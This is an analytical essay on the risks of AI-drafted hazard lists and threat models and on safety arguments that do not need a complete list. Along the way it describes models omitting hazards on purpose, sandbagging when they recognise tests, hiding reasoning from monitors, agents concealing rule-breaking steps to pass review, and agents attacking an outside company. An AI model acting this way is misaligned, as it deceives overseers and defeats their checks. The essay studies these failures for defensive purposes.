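**Unfamiliar errors.** AI agents may make mistakes that a person wouldn't. People who review human hazard lists know roughly where to look, because teams tend to neglect maintenance, management and combinations of failures. An AI might cover all of these and omit something elementary that reviewers don't check for, because any engineer would have included it. This looks like the easiest of the five problems to deal with, since people include elementary hazards when they make their own list.

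Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors, so agreement between their hazard lists is poor evidence that nothing is missing. The same is true of repeated runs of one model.

AI agents can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers have to hurry. A long hazard list also looks thorough. To check whether a given hazard is missing from a list of 2,000, a reviewer has to rule out every entry that might describe it in other words, and few reviewers will do that often.

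Future research may rely on concepts that humans don't have, and reviewers may then be unable to evaluate a model's arguments about hazards. The model might omit a hazard because it has an argument that the hazard cannot occur. Recording the argument would hardly help a reviewer who can't follow it. The model might also describe a real hazard in terms so unfamiliar that reviewers delete it as nonsense.

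### Why the entry is missing

If a draft for the tank has no entry for the wrong liquid, the model may be unable to conceive of that hazard. It may know about the hazard but have learned in training to write what reviewers reward. Or it may have left the hazard out on purpose. The draft looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different check.

If a model can't generate the idea of a hazard, repeated prompting and better incentives won't make it list that hazard. The idea has to come from elsewhere, such as a model with different training, a person or an incident. Systematic prompts help when the hazard is a new combination of things the model can already describe. A row for height on the worksheet would probably have been enough for the Danish team.

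When training causes a model to omit a hazard, the model still has the knowledge, so a direct question may elicit it. For example, a model that left a violent reaction off its list might describe it when an analyst asks what would happen if a driver delivered a different liquid. A developer could measure this by asking the model about each known hazard that it leaves off its lists. If it answers most of the questions correctly, the developer should change what training rewards, for instance by scoring drafts against hazards discovered later instead of a rater's impression.

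Debate, in which two AI agents argue about an answer and a person judges the dispute, might also help. If an agent were rewarded for naming omitted hazards, the judge would only have to decide whether a named hazard is real, which is usually easier than thinking of it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can combine many correlated pieces of evidence, but that matters less when the dispute is about a single hazard. A more serious weakness is that the second agent may have learned the same habits from the same raters.

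The hardest case is a model that leaves out a hazard on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agents aren't scheming. A reviewer can't rely on anything such a model says about its own list, and the model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. OpenAI has a research category for a similar behaviour, sandbagging, in which a model responds to an evaluation differently from how it behaves under real conditions. The useful checks are those that don't depend on the model's honesty, such as an independently written list and limits on how far decisions can rely on the model's draft.

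Developers can also rehearse the review of AI-drafted threat models. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. In a version for threat models, the agent would leave out known hazards. This would show how often reviewers notice missing hazards, but only for the kinds of omission the first team thought of.

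The table shows which checks could reveal the missing hazard.

| Check | The model can't conceive of it | Training taught the model to omit it | The model omits it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| more drafts from the same model | no | sometimes, if the wording varies | no |
| a draft from an unrelated model | if its blind spots differ | if its raters rewarded different things | if it doesn't share the aim |
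| people list hazards before reading the draft | if they know of the hazard | if they know of the hazard | if they know of the hazard |
| asking the model about that hazard | no | often | unreliable |
| testing the model on hazards withheld from it | shows that it misses such hazards | shows it, and can guide retraining | unreliable |

Somebody must already know of a hazard to ask about it or withhold it. None of these checks would reveal a hazard that neither the people nor any of the models can identify.

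### Repairing failures that people have already named

AI agents do well at alignment research when people supply the list of failures to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to reduce in smaller language models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, running it for about half an hour and checking the score.

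For each failure, the agents tried to improve the score on three to five benchmarks. The result on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. This is a good rule for preventing narrow fixes. A method that achieves half the possible improvement on each of three deception benchmarks scores 0.5. Adding a fourth benchmark, for a form of deception the method doesn't affect, drops the score to 0. But if nobody has thought of that form of deception, there is no fourth benchmark and the score stays at 0.5.

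For each of the ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. They don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

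Their conclusion is limited to well-characterised failures. They chose this kind of task partly because benchmarks can show whether a fix works, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of tasks that only human judgement can assess. In a further experiment they used automated researchers to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and cautioned that results on ten failures don't directly apply to alignment overall. The agents got no credit for identifying failures beyond those ten, so the study doesn't show how good they are at finding new ones.

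The agents' scores kept improving while the variety of their ideas stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, so the improvement did not come from a wider search. Methods that agents had tuned to a single benchmark did not generalise. A short list of tests can therefore omit some failures and also lead to fixes for the listed failures that work only on those tests.

Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4 per cent for cheating. In some of these, an agent hid a step that broke the rules, such as using benchmark data, so that its method would pass an automated review. The task was not hazard identification, but these cases show that current models sometimes leave out information that a reviewer would hold against them. The monitoring can't show how many such cases it missed.

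### The case for letting an AI draft

Human hazard lists set a low standard. The Danish HAZOP found about a third of the hazards visible on the diagrams, and Baybutt described teams too tired or bored to think carefully. AI companies' frameworks for the most advanced systems scored almost nothing for finding unknown risks. A language model can apply every guide word to every part of a design without tiring, and can draw on far more accident reports than any engineer has read. The search costs so little that a developer can repeat it after every design change, which no human team would do.

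Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains errors, but argue that AI errors will be harder to find. Even if they are, AI drafts could still be no worse than human ones. Suppose a human draft omits 40 hazards and reviewers find half of them, leaving 20 missing. An AI draft that omits 15 is more complete even if reviewers find none of them.

The fair comparison is between people working alone and people working with an AI for the same amount of time. The result probably depends on how the people and the AI divide the work. In an invented example, a system has 100 hazards, of which people alone would find 60 and a model would find 70. If the people write their list first and the two searches are independent, about 42 hazards should appear on both lists, so the combined list has about 60 + 70 − 42 = 88. If the people start from the model's draft and notice only a fifth of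 the 30 hazards it missed, they end up with 76, which is still more than the 60 they would have found alone.

The result changes if the system is so unusual that the model finds only 40 of the 100 hazards. People who start from its draft and notice a fifth of the 60 it missed end up with 52, fewer than they would have found without the AI. If they write their own list first and then combine it with the model's, they have 76.

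The figure of one fifth is made up, but it is plausible that people who can find 60 per cent of the hazards alone would notice a much smaller share of those missing from a draft. The mechanics who saw a pruned fault tree gave too little weight to causes they knew well, and an AI draft could influence reviewers in the same way, especially if it is long and well written. Having people list hazards before they read the draft reduces this risk but takes more of their time, and a company racing its competitors may skip it.

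Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help settle the matter for research in general. Non-experts would work on problems that researchers solved too recently for the model to have learned the answers, and the experimenters would vary how people and agents work together. A version for hazard lists could compare people working alone, people who write a list before seeing the AI's draft, and people who start from the draft.

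The argument for AI drafting is that it produces a longer list of hazards, which doesn't justify more confidence that the list is complete. In the favourable example, the people and the model together still miss 12 hazards. If the people would have called a list of 60 "probably incomplete" but call a list of 88 "comprehensive", their safety assessment is worse even though the list is better.

### Who lists the drafter's hazards

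An AI that drafts threat models could itself lead to harm. It may omit hazards, invent them, or bury serious ones under trivial ones, so a developer that relies on it needs a list of these problems too. If the same model drafts that list, as when Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA tool analyse itself, a hazard that the model can't identify will be missing from both the threat model and the list.

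Bowkis and colleagues include this regress in what an assessment must cover. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must estimate both the probability that the agent is not scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

Ordinary engineering has a similar regress, and it usually stops quickly. A HAZOP team can fail in many ways, but a manager doesn't run a second HAZOP on the team. The manager checks whether the right people attended and had enough time, which is far easier than checking whether the plant is safe. The regress is harmless as long as each level is easier to judge than the one below it.

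A developer could arrange this by having an older, well-understood model draft the threat model for a new one. Years of use would have revealed many of the older model's faults. But it would probably identify fewer hazards than the newest model, and a wide search is the main reason to use an AI. A developer that prefers to use the newest model first needs a threat model for it, which the previous model may well have helped draft.

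An omission can then pass from one generation to the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If all the models miss the same hazards, so that the assessments are either all sound or all flawed, the chance rises to 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, however, no later model will find what the first one missed.

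OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats fully automated AI research as a critical capability, partly because new risks could then emerge faster than people can identify them with current oversight practices. People would then have less time to check each threat model, while relying more on the AI systems that drafted it.

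## Safety arguments that do not need a complete list

Engineers run chemical plants and nuclear reactors without complete lists of hazards. They rely partly on protections that work against causes nobody listed, and partly on evidence that doesn't require naming particular hazards. A developer whose threat model came from an AI could try the same methods, but several depend on conditions that a storage tank meets and an AI system may not.

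### Limits on consequences

Storing less material limits the size of any spill, and this argument doesn't need a list of causes. A tank that holds ten tonnes can't spill a hundred, whether the cause is a jammed valve, a power surge or something nobody has imagined. Trevor Kletz, the chemical engineer who wrote on HAZOP, promoted this idea for much of his career as part of what he called inherently safer design.

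In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped and thousands of people died. Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, blamed sabotage by an employee, while others blamed workers who were washing out pipes. The chemical was an intermediate that the plant made for use in a later step. If the plant had been designed to store little of it, neither cause could have released much.

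Capping the tank's size creates more chances to connect the wrong tanker, because a tank a tenth of the size needs ten times as many deliveries. If the harm is proportional to the amount in the tank, the average yearly harm from wrong deliveries stays the same, although the worst single accident is ten times smaller. The cap also limits only the quantity of liquid, so if the wrong liquid turns the contents into something more poisonous, ten tonnes may do more harm than the owner expected.

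It is hard to find an equivalent of the ten tonnes for an AI system. One candidate is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, which a developer could try to keep out of the training data. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that developers can remove it completely, because there is so much data. This limit also requires a list of the knowledge to remove.

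Restricting what a model can reach works better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. An agent with no route to outside computers can't attack them, even for a reason the threat model left out. But this restriction is a barrier that can fail, whereas a small tank stays small without anything having to work. OpenAI introduced the restriction after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it now thinks that developers shouldn't rely on closed test environments alone.

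A less capable model may be the closest match to a small tank. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. This argument doesn't depend on a list of threats, so it holds no matter how poor the AI-drafted threat model is.

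The limits are so far only a proposal, and the details are less convincing. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity score doesn't limit the possible harm the way tonnes of a chemical do, because two models with the same score can have very different tools and permissions. Someone also has to judge when the safeguards are sufficient, probably by consulting the threat model. The limits would also be expensive for an AI company, because it sells capability. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

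Developers can also try to limit how long harm continues. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on detecting such an attack and taking the model offline within seven days. This could work against an unlisted threat if the attack does most of its damage after the first week and managers are willing to switch off a profitable product. It fails if somebody else already has a copy of the model.

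### Margins and layers

Nuclear regulators deal with unknown omissions mostly through safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. When the owner of an American reactor uses a risk calculation to justify a change to the plant, the NRC expects any calculated increase in risk to be small. It also expects the change to preserve margins and layers of protection, and the owner to monitor the results. These additional conditions compensate for completeness uncertainty, which comes from whatever the calculation left out.

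A margin is the difference between what a part can withstand and the most that engineers expect it to face. If a vessel can withstand 10 bar and its owner expects no more than 6, it will survive an unexpected rise to 9, whatever the cause. At Fukushima Daiichi, the ground at the first four units stood almost 4 metres above TEPCO's 2009 estimate of the highest tsunami. That was enough for a somewhat larger wave from an earthquake nobody had considered, but not for the 2011 tsunami. A margin covers unlisted causes only if they act through the quantity that has the margin, so a thicker vessel doesn't help if poisonous gas escapes through the vent.

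An AI developer can leave a margin by adding safeguards well before a model's test scores reach a worrying level. This helps with errors in measuring a known capability. But if the AI that drafted the threat model left out a capability, there may be no test for it and therefore no score.

Layers can cover more, because a later layer may stop an accident whose cause the designers of the first layer never thought of. Suppose a tank has three layers of protection and each fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail on one demand in a million. But if an unlisted cause also defeats all three at once on one demand in 10,000, the probability that they all fail is about a hundred times the calculated figure. Adding a fourth layer that the same cause also defeats would reduce that probability by only 1 per cent.

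At Bhopal, managers had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cool, the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and the flare meant to burn off the rest was out of service. These safeguards were separate equipment, but one loss-making business was responsible for keeping them all running.

Reliability engineers can partly allow for causes of failure they have not identified. When they calculate how often two similar components fail together, they often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures, say 5 per cent, will also affect the other. If each fails on one demand in 100, this assumption raises the chance that both fail from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. Engineers take the share from failure records, which include failures from shared causes that nobody has identified. An AI developer has no comparable records for a new kind of model.

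OpenAI also uses layers, relying more on closed environments and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls after release. It helps that the layers are very different. But if staff use the same AI-drafted threat model to decide what to train against, monitor and test, a threat missing from it is missing from all three. The lack of internet access would still protect against some of these threats. A developer could check each layer by asking whether it would work against a threat that the drafter had left out.

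A model's reasoning is another possible shared weakness. Monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down, and OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring is harder if the model omits its intention to cheat. If training taught a model to hide its reasons, the model could evade the monitors and look well aligned at the same time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in which OpenAI recommends keeping this reasoning from automated graders during training. The model then can't learn from its grades which thoughts to leave out. This is a good way to deal with a shared cause, but OpenAI had to identify the cause first.

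OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This testing can reveal routes that nobody listed, but it is less reassuring if the attacking models come from the same family as the model that drafted the threat model, because both may miss the same route.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Operating experience is also evidence about hazards nobody has listed. Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same probability *p* of failing. The probability of such a clean record is

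(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger *p* is, the luckier the record. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand clean trials therefore give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. The chance that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 per cent, because that chance also depends on what the engineer believed beforehand. If one of the 10,000 trials had failed, the bound would be about 0.00047.

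After 10,000 deliveries to the storage tank without an accident, the bound on the accident rate covers overflows, wrong liquids and fires together, including accidents from causes the engineers have never heard of. Calculating it does not require a list of hazards.

But it takes a very long time to learn about rare accidents this way. In an earlier example, the wrong liquid reacted in the tank once in 1,000 years, which is one delivery in 100,000 if there are 100 deliveries a year. To bring the bound down to this rate, the owner would need 300,000 clean deliveries, which would take 3,000 years. For accidents that would be unacceptable even once, the developer can't collect the evidence by waiting for failures.

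The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each failure. A spill is usually obvious, but an AI agent might leave a subtle security hole in a program that appears to work. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.0006. If they never recognise a particular kind of failure, the clean record gives no bound on how often it happens. The threat model influences what reviewers look for, so an AI that left a kind of harm out of it could also make the operating record look cleaner than it was.

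Future use must resemble past use as well. Suppose 1 per cent of future tasks are of a kind that the trials never included. For these tasks there is no evidence, so the only safe upper bound on their failure rate is 1. The bound for all tasks together is then

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103,

which is 34 times the original figure. The new tasks may well be harmless, but the 10,000 trials can't show it.

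A more capable model breaks this condition in a way that is hard to quantify. Users give it harder tasks and let it run for longer, and it can do things in old situations that its predecessor could not. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's tests for earlier models had not captured. Strictly, the count restarts with each new model. A developer can argue that a new model is similar enough to the old one for some of the evidence to still apply, but to do so the developer needs to know which differences matter.

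A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test violates the condition. If it recognised 9,900 of the 10,000 trials, only 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 3/100. The developer may not know how many trials the model recognised. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds for the rate that would block further progress. Tracking this is worthwhile, but a model could recognise a test without showing it.

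Limited release avoids some of these problems because the tasks are real. It is still useful for an AI system whose threat model is unreliable, if early failures are mild, visible and reversible. The developer has to justify that assumption without relying on the clean record.

### A list of doubts

Safety engineers can also search for weaknesses in the argument that a system is safe. They call a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. For the claim that the storage tank is safe, they might be:

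- **Rebutting:** the claim may be false, because the wrong liquid could react in the tank.
- **Undermining:** the evidence may be unreliable, because a technician tested the high-level trip before an electrician rewired it.
- **Undercutting:** the conclusion may not follow from the premises. The valve and the trip may both work, but that doesn't make the tank safe from a fire next door.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue that the more reasons for doubting a claim engineers eliminate, the more confident they can be in it. In an eliminative argument, the engineers write down what could be wrong with each claim, piece of evidence and inference, and then show why each doubt is unfounded. This is a useful correction to an ordinary safety case, whose writers can keep collecting supporting evidence without looking for evidence against their claims.

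Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, states that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt, so engineers who can't show that a list of hazards is complete will have the same trouble with a list of doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a widely cited method for building safety cases, compares defeaters (reasons for doubt) to hazards, and the search for defeaters to the search for hazards. If a team has removed eight of ten doubts, it may feel close to finished. If a new reviewer then adds another ten, the team has removed only eight of 20, although neither the tank nor the evidence has changed.

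The objection is right, but a list of doubts can include the doubt that a hazard is missing, even when nobody knows which hazard it is. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes this among its sources of doubt, along with personal bias, and suggests writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim. Whoever approves the system can then see in the safety case that the hazard list may be incomplete. Nobody can eliminate this doubt, though. Under the procedure that Barrett and colleagues describe, if investigators can neither confirm nor refute a doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it remain unsupported. In practice, someone has to accept the doubt as a residual risk. That requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the unknown hazard is, and Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making one.

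They provide a checklist of defeaters for arguments that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. The table lists the entries most directly related to completeness.

| Heading | What developers should consider | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | whether each step follows logically | add a "completeness claim" wherever a step assumes that the analysts have found all relevant cases |
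| Future-related uncertainty | whether they have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable | state the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor for unforeseen risks |
| Completeness uncertainty | interactions with surrounding systems | examine how weaknesses in outside security software could spread |
| Completeness uncertainty | unexpected side effects | look for cases where a local improvement destabilises a larger system |
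| Completeness uncertainty | conflicts between safety cases | compare the assumptions in each |
| Cognitive biases | risks beyond those that come easily to mind | include at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature |

The entries under "completeness uncertainty" are sensible, but they all concern interactions, a kind of omission safety engineers already know about. The entry on unpredictable risks is easy to satisfy with a paragraph admitting that such risks exist. An AI could write that paragraph and could also produce an unheard-of threat in seconds. The completeness claims are more useful because reviewers can use them to see exactly where the argument depends on the list.

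A safety case can depend heavily on a claim of completeness. Barrett and colleagues took a small part of the cyber safety case, in which seven components all had to hold, and calculated how much confidence each needed for the whole to reach 95 per cent. Treating the components as independent, they got 99.3 per cent, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one of the seven is a completeness claim that warrants only 80 per cent confidence, the total can't exceed 80 per cent even if the other six are certain. Few people could justify 99.3 per cent confidence that an AI-drafted threat model is complete. Barrett and colleagues point out that a different structure, with several separate arguments for one claim, might give higher confidence.

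They also tried using AI to judge how serious the doubts are. They gave 50 instances of GPT-4o mini 40 expert roles, such as economist and futurist, and had them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel estimated that seven of the doubts each had a 62 to 73 per cent probability of being justified. One of these, at 67 per cent, was that companies have incentives not to shut a model down. The estimate for an eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, was 19 per cent. Over ten repetitions, the results for each doubt varied by only a few percentage points.

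Barrett and colleagues value this consistency, and on 100 forecasting questions the panel was better calibrated than the users of the forecasting site Metaculus. But the experts' agreement is weak evidence because all 50 are the same model, and if that model tends to underestimate scheming, all 50 will. The experts also rated only the doubts that people gave them.

Human challengers are a better safeguard. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the safety case, and by outsiders. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does less harm if there is also a prosecutor. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. Someone involved said the reviewers found the problem partly because they were not set on confirming that the system was safe.

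Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should increase confidence or only restore what the doubt took away. The answer probably depends on how hard the doubt was to find and refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the reasons whenever somebody dismisses one. An AI drafter makes this problem worse, because it can produce 1,000 weak doubts, each with a good answer. A developer that counts eliminated doubts would then become more confident without learning anything.

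### Safety cases for training and deployment

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, criticise safety cases for advanced AI more broadly. In other industries, they write, a safety case covers a system from early design to decommissioning and reflects the decisions that made it safe. Safety cases for AI are mostly arguments that a system is safe to deploy because its developers tested it and couldn't find a problem. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering choices made throughout development rather than because they don't crash in tests.

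Their criticism matters for completeness because failing to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists if the list of problems to look for was short. Eliminating a hazard or reducing its severity can also protect against causes that no test covers. They suggest that AI developers follow the same order as other engineers, starting with eliminating hazards, and document the risk that remains. They also recommend hazard logs, and equate the "threat models" of AI researchers with what safety engineers call hazardous events.

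Feakins and colleagues are somewhat hard on the earlier work, though they acknowledge that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) briefly covers the whole life of a system, and that the field is new. That paper focuses mainly on deployment, but it already asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins and colleagues' own sample argument also depends on a list. It supports its top claim, that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, by examining two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They present these as examples and say it is unclear which events developers should include. But a real safety case with this structure would need to claim that its list of events is complete in order to reach its conclusion.

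OpenAI has since extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star", because new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

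This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, since it moves the argument to a stage when developers can still change how they train the model, but the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Their performance reviews would take into account the safety case and the response to any incident. A veto lets a manager act on a doubt that colleagues would rather ignore, but it doesn't help with a threat that none of them has thought of, unless they are willing to veto a run because the search for threats was poor.

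### Evidence about the search

To judge whether a search was poor, managers need to know who searched, by what method, for how long and why they stopped. A safety case could state, for example, that six people, two of them operators, spent 40 hours on a HAZOP with a global node, and that they stopped because they had found no new hazards in the last 20 hours. Even if the record shows that the search was careful, it can't show that the team found every hazard.

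Stopping rules usually get too little attention. A team should choose one in advance, or it may stop simply because its meeting time has run out. The 3/n bound can be used to estimate roughly how much assurance a rule provides. If new hazards turn up independently at a steady rate, 20 hours without one give an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 an hour. At that rate, another 100 hours could be expected to yield up to 15 more hazards.

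A developer can easily keep generating drafts with an AI drafter. If 1,000 drafts contained no new hazard, the upper bound would be 0.003 new hazards per draft. This bound applies only to further drafts from the same model with the same prompts and documents. The record should therefore include the model's version, its prompts and documents, its relation to the system under assessment, and the number of new valid hazards in each draft. Like a complete HAZOP record, it should also include any entries that people deleted and why.

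Three further practices would provide better evidence than more drafts from the same model.

If people write their own list before they see the AI's, they can catch a hazard that the AI omitted through ignorance, training or intent, provided that they know of it. The two defence contractors each spent about 350 hours on three related safety tasks. At $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues used for a researcher, that would be roughly $52,000 per contractor. This is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the work requires people who understand the system, and the company may be least willing to spare them. The defence project shows that companies can produce separate lists, but there seems to be no published trial in which people wrote a threat model for an advanced AI system before reading an AI's version.

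Once the AI's drafts are usually good, people may also put less effort into their own, and after some years few may be able to write one. A developer could watch for this by counting the confirmed hazards that appear only on the human list. If that number falls to zero, either the AI has become very good or the people have stopped trying. Testing both on known hazards that were withheld from them would help to show which.

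Drafts from differently trained models can reveal gaps that the models don't share, but they are less reliable for detecting deliberate omissions. The drafts cost very little, but experts have to compare them. Five drafts of 34 entries, at five minutes an entry, would take about 14 hours. A developer would also have to either describe an unreleased system to a competitor's model, which risks confidentiality, or use a possibly weaker model that it can run itself.

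Tetteh and colleagues tried part of this with their five models but did not establish how many of the extra entries in the longer analyses were real hazards that the other models had missed. The developer should investigate each new entry, but should not use the overlap between the drafts to estimate how many hazards remain.

**A log that stays open after approval.** Staff would keep adding hazards to the log from monitoring, incidents and outside reports. This is the only one of the three practices that can reveal a hazard none of the people or models had thought of, but something has to go wrong, or nearly go wrong, first, so it is of little use against a catastrophe that comes without warning. It requires staff to investigate incidents for as long as the system is in use, and someone with the authority to pause it.

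Conventional industries already keep hazard logs throughout a system's life, with mixed results. In the log for the Nimrod aircraft, a hazard stayed rated "improbable" despite repeated fuel leaks. An open log needs a rule that new evidence reopens the approval. For example, the rule could require a named manager to decide within a week whether the safety case still holds.

AI developers have tried something similar. OpenAI, for example, wrote new tests based on the failures of its long-running model. Its Frontier Governance Framework also allows risk assessment to continue after deployment, drawing on monitoring and incident investigations. This is close to an open log, but weaker, because the framework permits continued assessment without requiring it.

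When engineers add a hazard to the list, they should also try to find out why it was missing. If a driver connects the wrong tanker, for example, they should look for other hazards that involve outside suppliers. If an AI model drafted the list, they should check whether the same model wrote threat models for other systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. If this tracing also covered threat models, a developer that found a fault in the drafting model could identify the lists it had written and have someone else redo them.
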